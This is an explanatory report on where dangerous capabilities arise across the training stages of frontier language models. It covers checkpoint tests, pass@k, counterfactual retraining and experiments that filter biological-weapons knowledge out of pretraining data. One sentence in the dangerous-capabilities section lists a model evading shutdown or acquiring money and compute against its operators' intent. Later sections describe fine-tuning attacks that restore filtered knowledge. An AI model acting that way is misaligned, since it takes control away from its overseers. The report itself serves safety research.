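# Where dangerous capabilities arise in the multi-stage training of frontier AI models

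## What stages does a frontier model pass through?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. This report covers large language models, which are neural networks that read text and write it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model's abilities reside in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data and goal. A model that can help with a biological weapon or break into a computer network may therefore have gained the knowledge at one stage and the skill to use it at another. Researchers disagree about what each stage contributes, and the answer affects how developers and governments can control such abilities.

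*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) describes training as a sequence of phases, S = {Dᵢ, Jᵢ} for i = 0 to N, where Dᵢ is the data of phase i and Jᵢ is its objective, the quantity that training reduces. Each phase starts with the previous phase's weights, in practice by loading a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one moment.

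Because of this chaining, the same training can have different effects depending on what came before it. Liu and colleagues pretrained small models, of up to one billion weights, some on web text alone and others on web text with 20% computer code mixed in for much of the run. They then gave all the models the same final training on Python. In the largest model, the prediction error on Python ended at 1.888 with the earlier code and 2.174 without it. Adding mathematics to the earlier training made no difference to the Python result.

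### The stages in order

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model is trained to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers, program code and other text, none of which needs human labels. For a text x₁, x₂, …, the loss is the sum over all positions t of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), so the loss is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. A model that predicts the next word of a virology paper well has learned some virology, which is why developers generally credit pretraining with most of a model's knowledge.

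Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the data. Developers continue training the model on a smaller, curated dataset rich in mathematics, code, worked reasoning and questions with answers. They increasingly add trajectories, which are full records of an AI agent's attempts at a task, with its reasoning, its actions and the environment's responses. Mid-training uses anywhere from tens of billions to about two trillion tokens.

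Long-context extension enlarges the context window, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Developers keep the window short during pretraining because long sequences take a lot of compute. They later train the model on long documents, still by next-token prediction, and adjust how the network encodes a token's position. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) collects other developers' figures for this stage, which range from under 20 billion tokens for Nemotron Nano 2 to 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1. The timing also varies, with Llama 3.1 going through the stage before mid-training, Qwen 3 after mid-training, and GLM 4.5 only after supervised fine-tuning.

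The boundary between these two stages is loose, and "mid-training" has no settled definition. Liu and colleagues use the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training that keeps some general data in the mixture. They call a phase with no general data continued pretraining. A survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), includes context extension in mid-training, along with the gradual reduction of the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). Usage has changed even within one family of models. Long-context extension is a separate stage in Olmo 3 but part of mid-training in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026). *TrajLong* (2026) combines the two stages, using about 40 billion tokens of mid-training at a context of 256,000 tokens, 10 billion of them compiled from agents' trajectories.

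The model at this point, before post-training, is called the base model. In some pipelines it can already hold a conversation, although the name suggests a raw text predictor. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) reports that the team's largest model scored 92.1 on a benchmark of following instructions exactly at the end of mid-training, while four fully post-trained competitors scored between 91.4 and 94.3. The team had mixed instructions and conversations into the mid-training data.

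Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses, again by predicting tokens. SFT for Olmo 3's largest reasoning model used about 2.25 million examples. Some developers add preference tuning, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer and trains the model to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

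Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the source of the data. The model produces its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In the method that the K2 Team used, the model attempts each task several times, between 8 and 128 depending on the subject. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

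Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. It does not do this for text that came from tools or simulated users. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, as when the model fails a task in the same way every time, no attempt has a positive or negative advantage. The team discards the group because the model can't learn from it.

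Compute is a fairer measure of an RL stage's size than tokens, because it includes the machine time needed to generate and score attempts. K2-Horizon's web-search training ran 40 updates with 2,048 attempts each, at between 54,000 and 62,000 tokens per attempt. That is very roughly 5 billion tokens, most of them text that the search tools returned, compared with 15.1 trillion in pretraining.

Distillation is the training of one model (the student) on the outputs or output probabilities of another (the teacher). It is better thought of as a source of data than as a stage of its own, since it can enter at any point in training. Ettinger and colleagues used reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in mid-training, and reasoning written by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 in SFT. The K2 Team's pretraining data include about 1.2 trillion tokens of mathematical solutions generated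 by Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, part of some 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

### One pipeline in numbers

Few developers disclose enough for outsiders to follow a model's training from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI does for Olmo 3, and the table traces the version with 32 billion weights through to the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. Olmo 3 is far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the table is a better guide to the order of the stages than to how other developers divide their budgets. GPUs are the processors used for training.

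| Stage | Data | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.5 trillion tokens; 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 |
| Mid-training | Selected web text, mathematics, code, questions and answers, reasoning, instructions | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens, on 512 GPUs each; about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 34% long documents, 66% mid-training data | 100 billion tokens; about one day on 1,024 GPUs |
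| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with model-written reasoning and answers | About 2.25 million examples, each seen twice; four trial runs of 36 hours on 256 GPUs each |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | About 18 hours for a set of trial runs, 64 GPUs each |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code, instruction following, general chat | 750 updates in about five days; later extended to 2,300 updates |

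The first release took about 56 days to train, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million at two dollars per GPU-hour. Pretraining took most of that time and money, but a stage's size is a poor guide to its effect. The two mid-training runs together used less than 4% as many tokens as pretraining, yet over that stage the model's combined score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 on mathematics tests and from 29.8 to 39.7 on coding tests. A later stage can also reverse part of an earlier gain, as when long-context extension lowered the mathematics score to 61.4.

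The effect of preference tuning also depends on earlier training. By the end of SFT, training the Olmo model to imitate more reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made it worse. The team then paired those same responses with deliberately poorer ones and trained the model on the contrast, which improved it.

### Branches, loops and merges

Real pipelines rarely follow the straight line that the table suggests. The Olmo 3 team made three kinds of model from its base models: Think, which reasons at length before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning on examples. The team also merged checkpoints. The 32-billion-weight model that came out of mid-training was a merger of two runs that differed only in their random seed, so neither run produced the weights that went on to the next stage. The long-context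 checkpoint was likewise a merger of three checkpoints, and the SFT checkpoint a merger of two.

K2-Horizon's largest model, with 375 billion weights, was trained in a more complicated sequence. Pretraining ran in two phases. The second kept the weights from the first but discarded the optimizer's running record of past updates and used a new data mixture. Mid-training then covered 1.9 trillion tokens in four steps while the context window grew from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, with agent trajectories in the data from the start. From the mid-trained model, the team used RL to train five separate experts, in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then combined their weights into one model, which took a few minutes. They applied SFT after that, on 330 billion tokens, to repair weaknesses found in testing. This order, with RL before SFT, is the reverse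 of Olmo 3's. Two mid-sized models in the same family had no RL at all, and the smallest alternated between mathematics and coding RL, twice each, because a single round of mathematics had made its performance collapse.

Pretraining is prone to sudden jumps in the loss, which developers usually handle by returning to an older checkpoint and trying again. The K2 Team rolled its largest model back 40 times during pretraining, by at most 4,217 steps. Near one point of instability, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times and got through only after engineers went further back. The final weights come from the segments that were kept, and a good deal of computation went into branches that were discarded.

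### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm. The three most important kinds involve biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence, and autonomous action. A model could give someone trying to make or use a biological or chemical weapon real help beyond what a search engine would offer. In cyber offence, it could find and exploit software flaws and, in the extreme case, carry out a whole attack unaided. Autonomous action means pursuing long tasks without supervision, including tasks the model's operators never intended, such as acquiring money and computing power or evading shutdown.

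These families depend on different combinations of knowledge and skill. Much of the first rests on dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, developing a vaccine and developing a biological weapon draw on largely the same virology. Autonomous action rests more on agentic skill, the ability to pursue a task over many steps by using tools, reading the results and correcting errors. Cyber offence needs both, because a model might be able to explain a class of software flaw but fail to carry out the steps needed to exploit one.

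Knowledge and skill can change separately during training. Ettinger and colleagues compared two experimental mid-training mixtures of 100 billion tokens each. One favoured web text and question answering and left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning; the other did roughly the opposite. The model trained on the first mixture scored 27.5 in mathematics and 11.9 in coding, while the model trained on the second scored 60.8 and 35.6. On multiple-choice science questions, which depend more on recall, they scored 66.3 and 62.5. Benchmarks like these separate knowledge from skill only crudely, but the two models differed far more in mathematics and coding than in science.

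A model's refusal to do something is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because post-training usually includes examples of declining harmful requests. About 86,000 of the SFT examples for Olmo 3's largest reasoning model came from safety collections. Between the end of SFT and the end of the extended RL run, the model's score on safety tests rose from 64.8 to 83.6, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose only from 85.3 to 86.4.

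A low score can also be weak evidence. In a small trial, Ettinger and colleagues used mid-training data that included the special markers that separate speakers in a chat. The resulting model scattered those markers through its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0. They attribute the drop mainly to the grading program, which could no longer find the answers.

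The stage at which an ability arises determines where anyone can intervene. Data filtering, the removal of selected documents before training, can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model only if it covers the stage through which that knowledge would enter. Filtering web pages, for example, does not remove dangerous knowledge from a teacher model's outputs in the SFT data. Refusal training comes late and leaves in place whatever earlier stages put into the weights. A safety test applies to a particular checkpoint, and developers can continue training from that checkpoint afterward. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, the team continued its RL for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The extension took about an eighth of the GPU time of pretraining. A rule that applied only to large pretraining runs would have missed it, and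 a safety test at the first release would not have covered the resulting model.

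## What would show that one stage introduced a capability?

A training stage introduced a capability if the finished model would lack that capability without the stage. Researchers use three kinds of evidence to assess this causal claim. They can test the checkpoints from before and after the stage, or sample the earlier checkpoint many times to see whether it could already do the task occasionally. They can also remove or change the stage, rerun everything that follows it, and compare the two finished models. Only this last method, the counterfactual test, measures the causal claim directly. It is also by far the most expensive, so most evidence about large models comes from the first two.

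### Testing before and after

Checkpoint comparisons take little extra work, because developers save checkpoints anyway. They show when an ability became visible, but often not why. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports such a comparison for an open model for mathematics and web search. The developers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same data, so that it could answer questions properly, and then tested it. Between the end of pretraining and the end of mid-training, the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 35.83% to 74.12%. But the last checkpoint had three passes through the fine-tuning data and the earlier ones had two, so the developers treat the rise as diagnostic evidence and not as a matched causal test.

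A stage may also change two things at once. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-billion-weight model during training on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software. During one stage, the share of bugs it fixed on one attempt rose from 10.15% to 27.30%. That stage introduced agent trajectories into the data but also lengthened the context window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Fixing a bug takes a long session, so either change could explain the gain, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. Separating them would take two more runs, one with trajectories and a short window and one with a long window and no trajectories.

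Equal scores can also hide a difference between checkpoints. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, that both scored 3.5% on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained both with the same RL, which rewarded correct answers. The best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. A before-and-after comparison would credit RL with 5 points in one case and more than 50 in the other, although the RL was identical and the difference came from earlier training.

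### Sampling the earlier checkpoint many times

A single attempt at each problem can't tell a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but uses it unreliably. The usual remedy is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

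pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. With p = 0.01 and k = 128, the result is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. A model that fails 99 times in 100 will thus usually succeed at least once in 128 attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, saw a gap of this kind in OpenAI's early programming model Codex, which solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

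In practice p is unknown. The evaluator makes n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. Simply putting c/n in place of p gives a figure that is too low on average, because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function: guessing p too low raises it by more than guessing p too high by the same amount lowers it. Chen and colleagues instead consider every way of choosing k attempts from the n. There are C(n, k) such choices, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate is

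pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The estimator is unbiased because any k of the n independent attempts are also k independent attempts, so each such set is all failures with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a model succeeds once in 10 attempts and the evaluator wants pass@5. The estimate is 1 − C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 126/252 = 0.5, because a random half of the attempts has an even chance of including the one success. The cruder method gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

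A genuine success by the earlier checkpoint shows that the later stage did not create the ability from nothing. Failure is much weaker evidence that it did, because even if 64 attempts at a problem all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, at least one of 128 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

A test can miss an ability that a model has but rarely shows, as happened in Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026). Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, one at a time, then tested them on problems that combined the two. Before RL, none of the models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. After RL, two still solved none, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 47.6% on a single attempt. According to the training logs, Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts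 before RL, so it had the ability, but too rarely for the test to detect.

Using pass@k to measure capability also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. A further-trained version of Codex produced at least one working program for 77.5% of problems in 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the program with the highest average token probability for each problem, without running the tests, the figure fell to 44.5%. An attacker can often run 128 candidate exploits to see which one works, but a novice has no similarly quick way to check 128 laboratory protocols, so a 1% success rate is probably more useful in cyber offence than in biology.

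### Elicitation and creation

If the earlier checkpoint succeeds occasionally and the later one succeeds most of the time, the stage has elicited an ability. Saying that the stage created the ability is a stronger claim, because it means the earlier checkpoint could not have shown it in any feasible number of attempts. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to make this distinction precise. They define a model's accessible support as the set of outputs it can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. The budget has to be finite because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it could produce almost anything.

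Their argument starts from the way developers commonly set up RL. Training seeks a high reward but penalises the model for moving away from the base model, in effect minimising

(average energy) + β × (divergence from the base model).

The form is borrowed from free energy in physics. Energy here is the negative of the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If p₀(y) is the base model's probability of giving response y, and R(y) is the reward for y, the best solution is

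q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Training of this kind multiplies existing probabilities. Suppose a wrong answer is 1,000 times as likely as the right one, the right one earns 1 more unit of reward, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the right answer's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, making it roughly 22 times as likely as the wrong one. On a benchmark this would look like a new skill. But if p₀(y) is zero, q(y) is zero whatever the reward.

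Li and Liu distinguish four regimes, according to how far the base model is from the behaviour in question.

| Regime | Before post-training | What post-training does |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model shows the behaviour reliably in ordinary sampling | Makes it more stable, through examples or rewards |
| Tail reweighting | Successes are rare but turn up in many attempts | Makes the rare successes common |
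| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success needs a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes | Changes how attempts come about, through search, rewards for partial progress, tools or feedback from an environment |
| Unsupported | The model never gets there, and no example shows it how | Nothing, until new data or another kind of training supplies what is missing |

Demonstration-covered elicitation and tail reweighting stay within what the model could already reach. Barrier-crossing discovery extends it, and so counts as creation.

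A stage labeled "RL" may have done either of these. RL that stays close to the base model, with no outside source of information, mostly reweights. RL combined with search, or with an environment that returns new information, may take a model across a barrier. Supervised fine-tuning can also do either, because its loss function is the same whether the examples come from the model's own successes or from a much stronger teacher. Li and Liu point out that comparisons between the two methods are often unfair for this reason. When RL beats fine-tuning on ordinary examples, the advantage may come from selecting rare successes, so the fair comparison is with fine-tuning on successes selected the same way.

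Even RL with random rewards can raise a model's score. Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint from early in OLMo 2's mid-training on its own answers and assigned the rewards at random. Its score rose by 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and from 13.5% to 57.0% in the best run. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the training very likely elicited an ability the checkpoint already had.

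A weakness of the scheme, which Li and Liu largely concede, is that accessible support depends on the base model, the sampling method and the compute budget, and they offer no single way to measure it. If a behaviour appears once in 100,000 attempts, a laboratory that samples that many times may record it as a rare success, while one that stops at 1,000 will probably miss it. A claim that a training stage created an ability therefore means little unless we also know how many attempts failed before that stage.

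### Errors in the measurement

Pass@k rewards guessing when k is large. Random guessing on a four-option question has a 76% chance of producing at least one right answer in five attempts, which makes pass@k nearly useless for the multiple-choice tests common in biology. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a set of probability exercises with only 30 possible answers, where the baseline model solved every exercise when given 8,192 attempts. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Over five kinds of mathematics problem, the baseline scored 14.94% at τ = 0.2 and 1.10% at τ = 0.8, while the same model after one form of RL scored 22.66% and 11.98%. A high threshold removes lucky guesses but also removes rare, genuine successes, so it can't show whether training elicited a capability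 or created it.

Reading the reasoning is a better check for lucky guesses. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked at 25 school mathematics questions that a base model had answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also found valid reasoning behind most correct answers in a manual sample. The check still matters when comparing models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and the comparison then looks more favourable to RL. Guessing is a much smaller problem in programming, because a lucky guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

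Base models can also fail on format alone. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, rescored the stored outputs of base models and their RL-trained successors. The base models often wrote something like "The correct answer is B", while the RL models put the letter in a box, which is where many public grading programs look first. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain under these programs was 22.5 points for four pairs of models with 7 billion weights. The gain was only 4.0 points under a program that accepted either form, so 82% of the original gain came from format. Lyu found almost no format effect in a pair with 32 billion weights and a different training recipe, but *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes an improvement of about 29% on MATH-500 from rewarding any answer the grader could read, right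 or wrong.

The format problem is worse for agents, since a base model in standard agent software often produces malformed commands. Qin and colleagues address this by starting each task with the first few steps of another model's trajectory, which the base model then continues as plain text. They checked that these steps did not reveal the solution, but the steps may still point the base model to the right files, so the method could overstate what it would do alone.

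The last problem is that test questions can leak into the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, but in none on a newer benchmark. If a later stage makes such a model better at recalling answers, it will look as if that stage taught mathematics. Random rewards gave no reliable gain on freshly generated arithmetic, so Wu and colleagues believe leakage is why such rewards seem to help Qwen. However, Mao and colleagues did get gains from random rewards on freshly generated problems, so leakage can't be the whole explanation.

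Leakage affects agent benchmarks too. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Prior exposure may therefore account for part of any gain on that benchmark, including the jump from 10.15% to 27.30%. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but the company's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

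### Removing the stage and retraining

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, set out the counterfactual test formally. Let θ be the finished model's weights, θ₋ₛ the weights that the same process would have produced without stage S, and γ a measure of performance. The effect of the stage is

τₛ = γ(θ) − γ(θ₋ₛ).

A researcher trains θ₋ₛ by returning to the checkpoint before S, skipping S and running all the later stages. This is the strongest of the three tests because it holds the rest of the process fixed and compares finished models, so it accounts for what later stages would have done anyway, which a before-and-after comparison misses. It still needs a good benchmark and the same careful grading of both models.

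*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares the same base model after identical fine-tuning, with and without 100 billion tokens of mid-training beforehand. The version with mid-training scored 63.2% on SWE-bench Verified and the version without it scored 61.2%, and a gap of about two points persisted through 20 steps of RL. Checkpoint comparisons in other models show far larger gains during mid-training. The models and data differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but later fine-tuning can evidently supply much of what a missing stage would have given. Removing a stage can therefore fail to show that it teaches a skill, because if either of two stages would be enough to teach it, removing only one changes nothing.

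Developers almost never run the test on a frontier model, mainly because of its cost. Any change to pretraining means paying to repeat pretraining and every stage after it. Even for a model as small as Olmo 3, that would take weeks. One extra run may not be enough, because two runs that differ only in their random seed end with different weights. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes small pretraining runs that were identical except for one passage of 194 tokens, inserted at step 200 of 9,536. The distance between the final weights with and without the passage was 44.1% of the distance produced by changing the seed. The barrier between the two models, which is how far the loss rises on a straight path from one set of weights to the other, was 3.0% of the barrier produced by changing the seed.

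Three alternatives take less compute than running the full test on a large model. Researchers can keep pretraining fixed and change the later stages. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), for example, applies RL directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints. Researchers can also run the full test on small models, though a small model may lack the capability altogether. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate a stage's effect without retraining, by calculating how each update would have carried through the later updates. In a face-photograph classification task, their estimates correlated with the results of actual retraining at 0.84 for the last of three stages but only 0.55 for the first. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage begins, so the method is least reliable for pretraining, the stage where retraining takes the most compute.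 They write that it is an open question whether the method can work for large models at all.

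## Does hazardous scientific knowledge come from the pretraining corpus?

The evidence so far indicates that hazardous factual knowledge comes largely from the pretraining corpus. When researchers remove documents on a hazardous subject from a model's training data, the finished model knows much less about that subject, while its knowledge of other subjects stays about the same. This is a form of the counterfactual test that removes one subject from the data instead of a whole training stage.

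Filtering the pretraining data could have had little effect if models had worked out specialist facts from ordinary biology, or if those facts had been scattered too thinly across ordinary web pages for any filter to find. Nearly all of the experiments used small models and harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, which limits how far the results apply to frontier systems.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

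*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of this kind. Researchers from the non-profit group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained a family of models with 6.9 billion weights each. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of English web pages. Mid-training used another 50 billion tokens, half of them from new web text and most of the rest from academic papers (23%), sets of instructions and exercises (17%) and Wikipedia (7%). One model trained on all of this data. The others trained on filtered versions and used some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

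The filter began with a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. The team used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract the terms from papers that experts had selected as relevant to biological threats. About 91% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, which estimated how likely each document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team discarded documents that scored above a set threshold. For some models, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms.

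On its own, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in the team's test sets, but only between 44% and 58% of the documents it caught were relevant. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which appear in plenty of harmless text. Building and running the full filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

### What the models were asked

The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need but harmless in itself. One question asks which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

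A model can score well above chance on the benchmark without knowing the science. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, where random guessing scores 25%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the options without the question. The team therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, leaving 868. They also made a completion test of 1,076 questions, in which the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length and takes the most probable answer. This test depends more on recall because the model never sees the options together and can't compare them.

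Scores in the table are percentages, and MMLU measures general knowledge. The lenient classifier discarded a document only if it assigned a probability above 50% that the document was relevant, while the ordinary setting used a threshold of about 1%.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Multiple choice | Completion | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
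| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 |
| Blocklist and lenient classifier | Blocklist and lenient classifier | 38.02 | 29.37 | 44.13 |

With any of the ordinary filters, the completion score fell to about chance. The multiple-choice score fell by 6 to 9 points but stayed well above chance, most likely because the models could eliminate implausible options. Other possible explanations are that some hazardous text slipped through the filter or that the models inferred some answers from general biology, but these are less likely because either would also have raised the completion score.

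O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering had only minor effects on general ability, including on high-school and college biology questions. MMLU scores fell by less than two points, and by only 0.1 with the blocklist in pretraining and both filtering steps in mid-training. The biology results matter for the causal claim because the blocklist also removed much harmless biology. If the models had become worse at biology in general, they should have done worse on those questions too.

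The team also checked whether the filter had removed too many multiple-choice questions, which would leave a model unfamiliar with the format. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 more documents in that format, all screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

Much of the knowledge evidently came from a small set of documents. The lenient filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of mid-training documents, yet it lowered the completion score 59% as much as the harshest filter did.

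### Which of the two stages?

The team filtered the mid-training data in every finished model whose pretraining data they had filtered, so the comparison shows only that the knowledge comes from the text of the two stages combined. Two more models would have separated the effects of the stages, one with only the pretraining data filtered and one with only the mid-training data filtered. The first would be especially useful to a developer who filters web pages and later adds a large collection of scientific papers.

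Checkpoints from the end of pretraining give a partial answer. According to its model page, EleutherAI's unfiltered baseline, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, scored 36.06% on the completion test before mid-training and 36.34% after it. A model whose pretraining data were filtered with a blocklist scored 25.65% before mid-training. Nearly the whole gap in recall between the two models existed before mid-training, even though the mid-training data were much richer in scientific papers.

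On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the unfiltered model rose from 38.25% to 42.97% during mid-training. Models with blocklist-filtered pretraining also improved, by 0.7 or 2.1 points depending on the mid-training filter. Practice with exercises probably explains part of the unfiltered model's gain, and the scientific papers may explain the rest. Differences of a point or two between single training runs may also be noise. At least for this subject, pretraining seems to have supplied most of the facts, while mid-training made the model better at answering questions about them.

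This division depends on the training recipe. Mid-training used only a tenth as many tokens as pretraining, and a developer who put more specialist material into mid-training would presumably move more of the learning there.

### Fine-tuning and open books

If a model lacks hazardous knowledge, an attacker who has the weights must teach the model that knowledge, which should take more work than removing a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the 24,453 papers that come with WMDP-Bio, which include the sources of the benchmark's questions. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. The team estimates that filtering withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as the best existing safeguards applied after training.

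The attack still took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. EleutherAI, in a blog post also titled *Deep Ignorance*, therefore claims only "tamper-resistance" and expects that enough good data would eventually restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think such data would be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and an attacker would need more dangerous material than those contain.

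In the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned a filtered model on some of the text that the filter had removed. They used about 150 million tokens from the 80,000 mid-training documents that the classifier rated most likely to be relevant. This restored less of the hazardous knowledge than the same quantity of WMDP papers did, especially on the completion test. The removed documents are a less concentrated source than the papers on which the WMDP questions are based, although the team expects the difference to shrink for an attacker who has everything the filter removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines whether this kind of resistance extends to models trained on protein sequences.

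Filtering did not stop a model from using knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read a technical passage and draw an answer from it. A filtered model with a search engine could therefore recover much of the removed information, if it is public. The researchers add that a person could also search for it directly, so the model may provide little extra help in such cases.

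Two other results show the method's limits. The team tried adding false biology to the mid-training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to overwrite than ignorance, but this had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores. They also tested models that another group had trained after filtering out toxic and harmful text. These were only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and they were easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which need no special knowledge.

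### Anthropic's paired models

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment that Anthropic ran at about the same time. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on data from which a classifier had removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. Anthropic described the models only as medium-sized and did not publish the share of documents removed.

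Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33.

The headline figure can mislead because the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. Filtering removed a third of that measured knowledge, which lowered the score by only 2.9 points. Subtracting chance is still reasonable, since a model that knows nothing scores 25%.

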